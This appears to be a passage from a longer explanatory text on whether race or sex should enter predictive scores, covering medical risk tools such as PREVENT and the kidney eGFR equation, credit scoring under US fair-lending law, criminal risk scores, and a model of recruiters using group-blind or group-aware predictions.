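| Disease | Tool | Risk it predicts | Cutoff | What people above the cutoff are offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke | Pooled cohort equations (2013) | Next 10 years | 7.5% | A statin, which lowers cholesterol |
| Breast cancer | Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool | Next 5 years | 1.67% | Tamoxifen or raloxifene, as prevention |
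| Lung cancer | Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool | Next 5 years | 2.0% | A screening CT scan |

The heart disease and breast cancer samples came from NHANES, a national health survey, in the years 2011 to 2018. The heart disease sample covered adults aged 40 to 79 who had no history of heart disease or stroke and had never taken a statin, and the breast cancer sample covered women aged 35 and over. The lung cancer sample was about 54,000 people at high risk who joined a screening trial between 2002 and 2004. About 90% were white, so the researchers reweighted the sample to match the ages, sexes and races of Americans between 40 and 80.

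Some of the inputs are rough. NHANES does not record how many of a woman's close relatives have had breast cancer, so the researchers drew a value at random, using the rate for her racial group (12% for white women, 8% or 9% for the others). The heart disease equations have one version for Black people and one for white people, and the white version is applied to everyone else.

### How the researchers made race-blind scores

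They did not have the data to train new models without race. Instead they averaged each tool's predictions over the races a person might have:

blind risk for features x = sum over races r of P(r given x) × aware risk for x and r.

The probabilities came from a regression on the tool's other inputs. In an invented example, the lung tool gives a certain kind of smoker a risk of 3.0% if he is Black, 2.4% if white, 1.5% if Asian and 1.2% if Hispanic. If 80% of such smokers are white, 10% Black, 6% Hispanic and 4% Asian, the race-blind risk is 2.35% for all of them. A Hispanic smoker would then get a scan that is not recommended under the race-aware score.

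This is the same pooled average as in the maths-test example, but here the researchers assume that the race-aware scores are correct, so estimation noise plays no part and the dominance regime cannot occur. Under this assumption, including race can only help, and the study measures how much. A race-blind model trained from scratch might do better than these averages, because it could use other inputs that correlate with race.

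The race-blind scores were badly *miscalibrated* for some groups, meaning that the predicted risks did not match the groups' actual rates of disease. The predicted risks were too low for Black people for heart disease and lung cancer, and too high for Asian people for breast and lung cancer and for Hispanic people for lung cancer. They were about right for white people, the majority group.

### What the changed decisions are worth

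To value a decision, the researchers count the benefit of treating or screening somebody who has or will get the disease as 1 unit. Every treatment or scan also has a cost c, which covers money, side effects and lost time. Doing nothing scores zero. For a person with risk r, the expected value of intervening is

r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c.

Intervening is worthwhile when r is above c. If guideline writers set the cutoff t at the *point of indifference*, where benefit and cost are equal, then c equals t. With a 7.5% cutoff, treating a person with a 10% heart risk is therefore worth 0.10 − 0.075 = 0.025 units, and treating a person with a 7.5% risk is worth nothing. The *net benefit* is the total of these values over a population.

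| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who get the same decision from both scores | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the race-blind score, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Net benefit added by including race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
| Increase | 0.5% | 4.5% | 1.1% |

Among people whose decision changed, the added benefit averaged about 0.01 units for heart disease, 0.0035 for lung cancer and 0.0016 for breast cancer. Their true risks were therefore, on average, 1 percentage point or less from the cutoff.

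The gains were largest for the groups whose race-blind scores were furthest off, namely Black people for heart disease, Asian women for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. No group gained more than 17 units per 10,000. The two kinds of score picked out people with nearly identical age distributions, which matters because preventing disease in a younger person may save more years of life.

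An earlier study by the same team, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), avoids the averaging step by fitting a race-blind model directly. The model predicted diabetes from age and body mass index in about 18,000 people. About 2% of Asian adults with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, and adding family history, income, health insurance and several other inputs did not fix the miscalibration. Even so, 84% of Asian adults and between 93% and 97% of the other groups got the same screening advice whether or not the model included race. If a screening costs $100 in money and trouble, including race was worth about $1.50 per person, and nearly $8 per Asian adult.

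Small gains per person can add up. In the American cholesterol guideline, the *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*, Blumenthal and colleagues count about 70 million adults whose eligibility for drug treatment depends on their estimated risk. At 2.0 units per 10,000 people, including race would add roughly 14,000 units across that population.

### Why squared error overstates the stake

A man whose true heart risk is 18% and whose race-blind score is 12% loses nothing from the 6-point error, because both numbers are above the 7.5% cutoff for offering a statin. A second man, with a true risk of 8.5% and a race-blind score of 6.5%, has a squared error one-ninth as large but misses out on the drug. His loss is the distance between his true risk and the cutoff, which is 1 point, or 0.01 units.

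Squared error is exactly twice the total harm that a wrong score would do if doctors applied every cutoff from 0 to 100% in turn. If a person's true risk is r and the score is s, the score does harm at a cutoff t only when t falls between r and s, and the harm is then the distance from r to t. Adding up this harm over every cutoff gives the area of a triangle, (r − s)²/2. In practice, doctors apply one or a few cutoffs, and most patients are not close to any of them.

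Squared error is therefore a reasonable measure when nobody knows what cutoff the users of a score will choose, but a poor one when the cutoff is known and sits at the point of indifference. Coots and colleagues used a single cutoff per disease and note that more cutoffs could mean more changed decisions. The 2026 cholesterol guideline has three cutoffs.

### Rationing

When there is not enough of a treatment for everyone who would benefit, capacity sets the cutoff, which may be far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. The researchers consider a case in which only people with a heart risk score above 12%, roughly the riskiest quarter, can get statins. Suppose a race-blind score puts someone just below the cutoff when their true risk is half a percentage point above it. At the ordinary cutoff, that person loses 0.005 units of benefit by going untreated. At the 12% cutoff,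 the loss is 0.05 units, because a person with a 12.5% risk stands to gain ten times as much from statins as a person with an 8% risk.

Under this rationing, including race adds about 80 units per 10,000 for Black patients, over a baseline of about 533. In the diabetes study, limiting screening to the riskiest half of Americans raised the value of race-aware scores for minorities about tenfold. Breast cancer was an exception, with very small gains at every cutoff.

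Some of the 80 units are gained only because other patients lose benefit. If the number of places is fixed, a race-aware score might give a Black patient with a true risk of 13% the place of a white patient with a true risk of 11%. The Black patient gains 0.055 units and the white patient loses 0.035, so the total rises by only 0.02. The researchers consider this change appropriate because the place goes to the person at higher risk. It also reduces disparities in their heart and lung examples because Black patients' risk is higher there, but they acknowledge that this need not always hold. Many American states followed the same principle, "equal treatment for equal risk", when they wrote race-aware rules for allocating scarce COVID-19 drugs.

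### The kidney equation and the case for race-free scores

The best-known race adjustment in American medicine was also used in a rationing system, where it moved Black patients down the queue. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which laboratories usually calculate from the blood level of creatinine, a by-product of muscle breakdown. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. Two widely used equations multiplied the result by 1.159 or 1.210 if the patient was Black (HCPLive, 2026).

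Patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. A white patient with an eGFR of 18 would qualify. A Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would get 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 after the race multiplier, and would have to wait until their kidneys got worse. The same multiplier also delayed referrals to specialists. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes years of delayed access to transplants.

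In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all laboratories immediately adopt an equation refitted without race. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, the task force's report, gives four reasons: the equation does not include race, its developers used diverse data, its possible harms do not fall disproportionately on any one group, and every laboratory could start using it at once. The third reason concerns how errors affect different groups, and none of the four is average accuracy. If the gap between groups in the data is real, the refitted equation has the usual bias of group-blind predictions, with estimates that are too low for one group and too high for the other.

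The task force also called for wider use of cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. If muscle explains the gap, measuring cystatin C instead would shrink it and leave less reason to include race.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, then barred equations with a race variable but let hospitals choose among the rest. It also told transplant programmes to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. The OPTN describes the study behind the race coefficient as possibly unreliable. According to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026), more than 21,000 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025, and Black candidates received about 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings. The analysis,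 by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, covered about 181,000 candidates. It was quasi-experimental, so other changes in the same period may explain some of the increase. Khazanchi and colleagues found only a short-term effect, as one might expect from a one-time correction to waiting times.

Critics of using race in medical scores have reasons beyond the kidney case. LaShyra Nolen, a hospital physician, argues in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* that race is a social and political category with no scientific basis, so a doctor who enters it into a calculator is treating a social label as biology. She adds that the heart calculator asked "Black, White, or other?", and doctors often had to guess the answer or raise the question awkwardly at the end of a visit. Others worry that race-based scores encourage belief in innate racial differences or stigmatise people who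 already face discrimination. A utility function that counts only treatment and disease leaves these harms out.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. The change is incomplete even for estimates of kidney function. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations were still urging the use of race-free estimates in medication decisions. In McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026), a panel of clinicians discussed how unevenly health systems had adopted the 2021 equation.

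### What the 2026 heart guideline does with race

In March 2026 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association replaced the pooled cohort equations with PREVENT, a set of equations that does not use race. The developers fitted PREVENT to about 3.3 million Americans and tested it on another 3.3 million. Blumenthal and colleagues write that race and ethnicity did not add predictive value. If that is right, the true difference in risk between racial groups is close to zero among people with the same inputs, and leaving out race barely reduces accuracy.

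PREVENT's predicted risks match actual rates better than the old equations' predictions did, overall and in every demographic subgroup. Nolen concludes that the science became more accurate once race was removed. But PREVENT's developers also replaced the old data, which came from people who had enrolled in studies between 1968 and 1990, and added kidney function as an input. These changes may account for the whole improvement. PREVENT is no better than the old equations at ranking people from low to high risk.

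PREVENT's estimates run 40% to 50% below the old ones, so the guideline lowers the cutoffs as well.

| Category | Old 10-year risk | PREVENT 10-year risk | Statin advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | Under 3% | Usually none |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Reasonable after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Recommended |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Recommended, at high intensity |

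About 25 million Americans are above the new 3% cutoff, compared with 26 million above the old 5% one. The new estimates also weaken the heart disease result in the three-disease study, which assumed the pooled cohort equations were accurate. Its figure of 2.0 units per 10,000 is at best a rough guide to what race would add to a current score.

The panel's method of choosing 3% also suggests that people near the cutoff may have more at stake than the framework of Coots and colleagues implies. A moderate dose of a statin cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by about 35%, so at a 10-year risk of 3%, about 95 people have to take it to prevent one event. About the same number have to take it to cause one new case of diabetes, mostly in people who were already close to a diagnosis. The panel says that the two outcomes are not equally serious. If a stroke is much worse than a diabetes diagnosis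 and the drug's other drawbacks are small, the benefits and harms balance at a risk below 3%, and a person whom a score wrongly leaves at 2.9% loses more than if they balanced at 3%.

The guideline still uses race and ancestry. It lists "higher risk ancestry", such as South Asian or Filipino, among the *risk enhancers* that a doctor may consider for a patient in the borderline category. Ancestry is not part of the score, but the doctor can consider it in the range where it is most likely to change the decision. The guideline also advises lower starting doses of statins for people of East Asian ancestry, who are more prone to side effects, and it grades calcium deposits in the arteries against percentiles for a person's age, sex and race. PREVENT has separate equations for women and men, and it can use a zip code, a possible proxy for race, to measure neighbourhood deprivation.

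A doctor who reads only a summary may miss the ancestry provision. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* lists several risk enhancers, including family history and inflammatory disease, but not ancestry.

### The case for keeping race

Supporters of race-aware scores argue that leaving out race can harm patients at higher risk. If Black patients have more heart attacks than white patients with the same test results, a race-blind score underestimates the Black patients' risk, and some will go without a drug that would have helped them. This argument doesn't require race to be a biological cause. Race can stand in for exposure to racism, which the other inputs don't record, and a score that ignores race may widen the health gap that its designers hoped to close.

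Including race in a risk score can also correct for racial differences in the quality of the data, according to Anna Zink and colleagues. Their work on colorectal cancer, which Madhusoodanan describes in *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, found that a race variable can reduce disparities under certain conditions. Suppose that clinics record white patients' family histories fully but miss half of the relevant cases among Black patients' relatives. A blank entry is then weaker evidence that a Black patient has no family history, and a race-aware score can allow for this.

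Coots and her co-authors take neither side outright. For diabetes, they write that the clinical gains may not justify using race if there are important reasons to avoid it, such as a loss of trust in medicine. For rationing, they advise more caution about either choice. They also point out that a better risk score can do little about some disparities. Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than white women but die from it at a 40% higher rate.

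### When the outcomes themselves are wrong

All the results so far in this section are based on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are correct. Coots and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold if a difference between groups comes from how doctors diagnose and record disease, a problem known as *label bias*. A race-aware model would then learn the recording error and apply it to every new patient in the group.

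A short calculation shows how large the error must be for this to matter. Suppose two groups are the same size and there is enough data to ignore variance. The first group's true risk is higher by Δ, and its outcomes are recorded with an average error of b, while the second group's are recorded correctly.

The aware prediction is wrong by b for the first group and exact for the second, so it adds b²/2 to the average squared error. The blind prediction lies midway between the two recorded averages. It is off by (b − Δ)/2 for the first group and by (b + Δ)/2 for the second, and averaging the squares gives

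(b² + Δ²)/4.

The aware model is therefore more accurate only if b is smaller in size than the true gap, Δ. The table shows the added squared error, in squared percentage points, when the true risks are 10% and 6%.

| Recorded risk, first group | Error b | Aware, average | Blind, average | Aware, first group | Blind, first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | +6 | 18 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| 12% | +2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
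| 10% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8% | −2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 6% | −4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 4% | −6 | 18 | 13 | 36 | 25 |

When doctors miss so much disease in the first group that its recorded risk is 4%, the aware model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. In the second row, the records overstate the first group's risk by 2 points, and the aware model is better than the blind model on average but worse for the first group. It is worse for that group whenever the records exaggerate the gap between the groups by more than a third of its true size.

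A designer sees only the recorded gap, and the aware model is more accurate if more than half of that gap is real. This holds for groups of any relative size. If both groups' outcomes contain errors, only the difference between the errors matters. The race term in the kidney equation with the 1.159 coefficient therefore improved accuracy only if Black patients' kidneys actually filtered more than about 8% better than those of other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex.

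When treatment depends on a cutoff, a moderate recording error may do no harm. In the fourth row, the group-aware model predicts 8% for the first group and 6% for the second, so a 7.5% cutoff still gives both groups the right decision. The group-blind model predicts 7% for everybody, so the first group goes untreated.

Ordinary testing cannot reveal the problem, because the test data usually contain the same errors. In the last row, the aware model would match the recorded outcomes exactly and the blind model would be off by a point for each group, although the blind model is closer to the truth. A designer needs outside evidence about the records, or an outcome that depends less on who gets medical attention. PREVENT's developers chose to predict heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary disease, and left out procedures to reopen blocked arteries because doctors vary widely in how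 often they perform them.

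## Sex in credit scoring

A lender's records show directly whether each borrower repaid, so errors in the recorded outcome are less of a worry than in medicine. The main weakness of these records is that they leave out everyone the lender turned down.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used such records to compare countries' rules on sex in lending. Their public data set covers more than 300,000 customers of Home Credit, an international company that makes consumer loans other than mortgages. The researchers simulated three legal regimes:

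- Lenders may collect an applicant's sex and use it in the model, as in Singapore.
- Lenders may collect it but not use it as an input, as in the European Union.
- Lenders may neither collect it nor use it, as in the United States outside the mortgage market.

For each regime, they trained logistic regressions and machine-learning models to predict default, then worked out which applicants a lender would accept and how much it would earn.

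INSEAD's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an article by Ovchinnikov, reports that a ban on using sex lowered profit by about 0.25% but increased discrimination against women by nearly 2.8 times. The researchers measured discrimination with *positive predictive values*, the share of approved applicants in each group who turn out to be good borrowers. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard. In one of the simulations, women's rejection rates fell by 30% to 50% when the lender could use sex, while men's stayed the same, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*.

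In simulations on one company's customers, machine-learning models predicted default better than logistic regressions, were more profitable and discriminated less. The underlying pattern is common, and CGAP's *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring*, a guide for lenders, reports that women often repay at higher rates than men but still find it harder to get loans.

### How a blind model turns away good borrowers

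Ovchinnikov explains the result with the example of a woman who has worked for three years and is as good a risk as a man who has worked for five. In an invented numerical version, a lender has records of 800 men and 200 women, matching Ovchinnikov's worldwide average of about 80% men among past borrowers. The lender earns $10 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $90 on a default, so it lends when the chance of repayment is at least 90%.

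| Years in work | Men | Men who repay | Women | Women who repay | Group-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 560 | 92% | 60 | 97% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 160 | 87% | 60 | 92% | 88.4% |
| 1 | 80 | 82% | 80 | 87% | 84.5% |

The blind prediction for people with three years in work is close to the men's rate, because most of them are men. The lender therefore refuses them all, including 60 women who would have been profitable customers. The next table compares this result with those of a group-aware model and a blind model that counts each woman four times in training.

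| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Approved men who repay | Approved women who repay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 70% | 30% | 92% | 97% | $1,540 |
| Group-aware | 70% | 60% | 92% | 94.5% | $1,660 |
| Group-blind, women counted four times | 90% | 60% | 90.9% | 94.5% | $1,180 |

Adding sex to the model narrows the average gap in approvals from 40 points to 10. As in the simulation by Kelley and colleagues, the model approves more women, and men's approvals do not change. But the aware model also introduces a decision disparity, because it approves a woman with three years in work and rejects a man whose application is otherwise identical.

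Leaving out sex barely changes overall accuracy. It adds about 3.4 squared percentage points to a risk of about 860. Nearly all of that 860 is noise, since even a borrower with a 92% chance of repaying sometimes defaults. The harm is concentrated among women just above the cutoff.

In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, Kelley says women would gain from a sex-aware model because they are more creditworthy than men and are a minority of the borrowers. The blind model's error is larger because women are a minority, but it would remain if they were not. If the people with three years in work were half women and half men, the blind prediction for them would be 89.5%, and the lender would still refuse them.

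A higher positive predictive value for women, meaning that approved women repay more often than approved men, does not prove that women faced a higher standard. In the example, the aware model applies the same cutoff to both sexes, yet the repayment rate is still 2.5 percentage points higher among approved women because some women are far above the cutoff. The fall in women's rejections is better evidence of harm than the figure of 2.8 times.

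Kelley and colleagues found that leaving sex out of a logistic regression does harm by distorting the weights on inputs that are correlated with it. In machine learning, the bigger problem is that the training software chooses and combines inputs differently when sex is missing. For example, if having children goes with a higher risk of default among men and a lower one among women, the two effects may cancel out in a model without sex, and the software may drop that input too.

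### Reducing the harm without using sex in decisions

A lender that may collect sex but not use it as an input can still rebalance the training data, by repeating women's records or dropping some of the men's, so that women make up more of it. In the last row of the table, this raises the prediction for applicants with three years in work to 90%. The lender then approves all of them, and the gap in approvals falls from 40 points to 30. But it now lends to 160 men who are bad risks, so its profit falls by almost a quarter. Kelley and colleagues found that rebalancing reduced discrimination in their data too, with varying losses of accuracy and profit. The lender can also use sex to choose the model's settings, such as the number of inputs, and leave it out when fitting the weights.

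A lender that operates in several countries could also train a model in one country to guess an applicant's sex, then use the guess in another that forbids asking. In the study, the guess was right for up to 91% of applicants, and using it cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. However, if 80% of applicants are men, a model that labels everyone a man is already right 80% of the time, and errors matter most for women mistaken for men. The method also complies with a ban on using sex in only the most literal sense, since the lender still uses a guess of it.

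### When knowing the group widens the average gap

Adding sex narrowed the gap in the example because two differences between men and women worked in opposite directions. Women had shorter work records, which reduced their approvals, but they repaid more often than men with the same record. If both differences favour the same group, adding sex widens the gap. Suppose the sexes swap work records, so that 70% of women have worked for five years and 20% for three, while 30% of men have worked for five years and 30% for three. The blind model then approves 70% of women and 30% of men. The aware model approves 90% of women and still 30% of men, so the average gap grows from 40 points to 60.

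Something similar probably applies to the American lender that *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited. The researchers studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that customers of an online platform took out in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without using race or sex. The researchers compared profits across groups, which is a better test than comparing default rates because a lender that prices risk correctly should earn similar returns from each group. They had to infer race from names and addresses, and sex from first names.

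| Borrowers | Yearly return on the loans |
|---|---|
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |

The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets were higher for men than for women, but it earned less from men. The researchers trace this partly to a sex-blind model that overestimated women's risk, so women paid too much. They could not see the lender's own risk score, so they tested a model they had trained on the same inputs.

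Adding sex to the model would lower women's prices relative to men's. The targets show that the blind model already rated men as riskier on average, so this change would probably widen the average price gap between the sexes. Women would still be better off, because they were overpaying.

A more accurate model would have the opposite effect for Black borrowers. The blind model underestimated their risk, even though the lender's targets for them were already among the highest. Adding race would therefore raise prices for a group that already paid for higher estimated risk, and would probably widen the average gap. Someone who supports sex-aware lending because it helps women needs a separate argument if the same rule would also let lenders use race.

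### Why controlling the inputs does not control the prices

In 2019 a woman could not get a higher credit limit on her Apple Card, although her credit record was better than her husband's and his limit was 20 times hers. Ovchinnikov quotes Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, as replying that it did not know customers' gender or marital status. New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair-lending law. The bank's reply describes only the model's inputs, so it could be true however large the gap in credit limits between men and women.

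Gillis and Spiess (2018), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, simulated how leaving out race affects mortgage prices. They used real 1990 applications from Boston, which included each applicant's race. The data did not show who later defaulted, so they estimated default probabilities from the lenders' approval decisions and adjusted them to match overall default rates. Gillis (2023), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing*, describes the simulated lender as learning from 2,000 past customers and then setting prices for 2,000 new ones.

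In Gillis and Spiess's simulation, excluding race had only a limited effect on the price gap between groups, and excluding a wider set of inputs could increase it. The first result is partly due to their assumption that race had no direct effect on default, which meant that leaving it out could not have changed accurate prices. The simulation shows that large price gaps can arise from income, credit history and debt alone. Gillis and Spiess warn against reading their figures as facts about real lending.

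The second result is less obvious, but simple arithmetic can produce it. Suppose that a short credit history adds 4 percentage points to the risk of default and a small loan subtracts 3. In a minority group, 60% have short histories and 70% want small loans. Among everyone else, the figures are 20% and 30%. The minority's average predicted risk is 0.4 points higher, because the smaller loans offset most of the effect of the short histories. If a regulator bans loan size as an input because it is correlated with race, the difference grows to about 1.4 points. (This assumes that the minority is a fifth of applicants, and that credit history and loan size are unrelated within each group.)

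In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis argues that regulators should stop relying on inputs and examine outcomes instead. This would apply to both intentional discrimination and neutral rules with unequal effects. Algorithms make such testing practical because a regulator can run a lender's pricing rule on a fixed set of applicants before the lender uses it and compare the results with those of other lenders' rules, which nobody can do with a loan officer. But the regulator still has to decide which gaps are acceptable, and a price gap that reflects real differences in repayment will look much like one that does not.

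A more careful way of controlling inputs is to train the model with sex included, then enter the same value for everybody when it makes predictions. This stops other inputs from standing in for sex. In the work-record example, entering everybody as one-fifth female gives predictions of 93%, 88% and 83% for five, three and one years in work. Predictions for short records are no longer raised because such records are common among women, so women's average prediction falls from 88.1% to 87.5%, although 91.5% of women repay. Gillis (2024) adds in *Orthogonalizing Inputs* that the method depends on estimating the effect of sex or race accurately. When inputs are strongly correlated, models can divide the effect among them in different ways and produce noticeably different disparities.

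### What American credit law allows in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in the 1970s, forbids lenders from basing credit decisions on sex, race and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender that used the group-aware model in the example would commit disparate treatment, and the model's accuracy would be no defence. Coots and colleagues note that lenders also leave out proxies for these characteristics to comply with the law, so using a model built to guess an applicant's sex would be legally very risky.

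For decades regulators and courts also recognised *disparate impact*, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Coots and colleagues explain that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a business reason for such disparities in lending. A blind model that overcharges women relative to their true risk would be vulnerable to a disparate impact claim.

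In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and the change took effect on July 21. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had then stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims too.

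The new rule also ends one way that lenders could lawfully consider sex in women's favour. The Act lets lenders set up *special purpose credit programs* for economically disadvantaged groups. Under the new rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use sex, race, colour or national origin to decide who is eligible for these programs, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*.

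The rule's future is uncertain. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association filed on October 29. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Fair Housing Act separately protects home loan applicants, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them.

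While the new rule stands, federal regulators of consumer credit check the inputs and largely ignore the outcomes, nearly the reverse of what Gillis proposes. A lender can leave an overestimate of women's risk in place and comply with Regulation B, but it breaks the law if it adds sex as an input to correct the error.

There are still serious reasons to ban the use of sex. The man with three years in work loses a loan because of something he can't change and because of how other men behaved, the objection that the Supreme Court upheld in *Manhart*. The ban is also easy to check. Gillis and Spiess point out that a lender can guarantee that an algorithm ignores an input, but nobody can guarantee this for a loan officer, whose discretion was the law's original target. Finally, if lenders could use sex wherever it predicts default, they could charge women more in any market where women repaid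 less often than men with the same record.

None of these reasons supports a ban on collecting data about sex. Kelley and colleagues recommend that lenders at least be allowed to record it, so that they can measure discrimination, and that they be held accountable for how they use it.

### Sex in criminal risk scores

Criminal courts face a similar choice. Women reoffend less often than men with the same group-blind score, so a judge who relies on that score may detain a woman who is a lower risk than a man who goes free. Women also tend to have shorter criminal records, which already lower their scores, so adding sex widens the average gap between men and women. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court accepted accuracy as a reason for a score to consider sex, which would not help a lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the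 judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. Leaving out sex would have lowered Loomis's score only slightly, because most defendants are men and the pooled average is close to the men's rate, but it would have raised the score of a woman with the same record much more.

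## A decision-maker with mistaken beliefs who sees the prediction

The second half of the model by Gillis and colleagues covers assistance, where the decision-maker knows the group and may be mistaken about how the groups differ.

Suppose a recruiter has to estimate the maths score of each graduate who applies for a job. As before, women average 78 and men 74, so the true gap Δ is 4. Scores have a standard deviation σ of 10, and the prediction comes from the scores of 50 women and 50 men. The recruiter has not seen those scores, but believes that women average 81 and men 71. The recruiter is right about the overall average, 76, but overestimates the gap, putting it at δ = 10.

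The recruiter is not certain of either figure. The model represents the recruiter's beliefs about the two means as independent normal distributions, each with variance τ². With τ = 2, the recruiter is about 95% sure that the women's mean is between 77 and 85. The recruiter then sees one prediction for each applicant and combines it with these beliefs in a statistically correct way, so any mistake in the decision comes from the starting beliefs or from noise in the data.

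### What each prediction can correct

The correct way to combine a belief with a measurement is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The group-blind prediction measures the overall average with a variance of σ²/n = 1. The recruiter's belief about that average has a variance of τ²/2 = 2, because it is the mean of two independent beliefs with a variance of 4 each. The weight on the prediction is therefore

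(τ²/2) / (τ²/2 + σ²/n) = 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

The blind prediction moves the recruiter's view of the average two thirds of the way to the figure in the data, but it does not change the believed gap. The covariance between the sum of the two means and their difference is the variance of the belief about women minus the variance of the belief about men, which is 4 − 4 = 0. For normal distributions, zero covariance implies independence, so learning about the average gives no information about the gap. The recruiter adds δ/2 to the revised average for a woman and subtracts it for a man, so the disparity is 10 in every sample.

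The group-aware prediction measures the mean of the applicant's own group. Its variance is 2σ²/n = 2, and the belief about that mean has a variance of 4, so the weight on the prediction is

w = τ²/(τ² + 2σ²/n) = 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3.

The recruiter's estimate for women falls from 81 to 79 on average, and the estimate for men rises from 71 to 73. The expected disparity is

(1 − w)δ + wΔ = 10/3 + 8/3 = 6.

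| Who decides | Prediction | Average decision, women | Average decision, men | Expected disparity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Group-blind | 76 | 76 | 0 | 105 |
| Algorithm alone | Group-aware | 78 | 74 | 4 | 102 |
| Recruiter | None | 81 | 71 | 10 | 109 |
| Recruiter | Group-blind | 81 | 71 | 10 | 109.4 |
| Recruiter | Group-aware | 79 | 73 | 6 | 101.9 |

The first two rows show the trade-off regime under automation. Under assistance, leaving out sex raises the disparity from 6 to 10 and adds 7.5 points to the risk, so there is no longer a trade-off.

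The blind prediction makes this recruiter slightly less accurate than no prediction would, because the recruiter's belief about the average was already right and the prediction adds only noise. The blind prediction would help a recruiter who was wrong about the average. For a recruiter who thought women averaged 75 and men 65, the risk would be 145 without a prediction, 113.4 with the blind one and 105.9 with the aware one. The disparity with the blind prediction would still be 10.

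The break-even rule from automation also has a counterpart here. A blind algorithm is wrong about the gap by Δ, whereas a recruiter with a blind prediction is wrong by Δ − δ. The aware prediction lowers the risk when the size of that mistake exceeds

2στ/√(4σ² + nτ²),

which is about 1.4 points in the example. As the recruiter's uncertainty τ grows, this approaches 2σ/√n, the break-even gap under automation. What matters under assistance is how wrong the person is about the gap, and the size of the gap itself drops out.

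### The two reversal theorems

Gillis and colleagues generalise the example in two large-sample theorems that do not require normally distributed beliefs. The *disparity reversal* theorem shows that, with enough past cases, a person who exaggerates the gap makes decisions with a larger disparity when using the blind prediction than when using the aware one. The *trade-off reversal* theorem shows that the aware prediction then also has the lower risk.

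With unlimited data, the aware prediction gives each group's true mean, so anyone who accepts it makes decisions with a disparity of Δ and a risk equal to the noise variance. The blind prediction gives only the pooled mean, so the disparity is the gap the person still believes in after learning that mean. In the example, the disparity approaches 4 with the aware prediction and 10 with the blind one, and the risk approaches 100 and 109 respectively. With 1,000 cases, the aware disparity is already 4.3.

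This result depends on two conditions. The person must not have ruled out the true means in advance, since no amount of data would then lead them to those means. The person must also still exaggerate the gap after seeing the blind prediction, which is a stronger requirement than exaggerating it beforehand.

A recruiter might know from testing hundreds of men that they average 74, but have only a vague belief (with a variance of 8) that women average 84. This recruiter expects a pooled average of 79. On seeing an average of 76 instead, the recruiter can only conclude that the guess about women was too high, and the believed gap between women and men falls from 10 to 6. With unlimited data it would fall to 4, and the blind prediction would do as well as the aware one.

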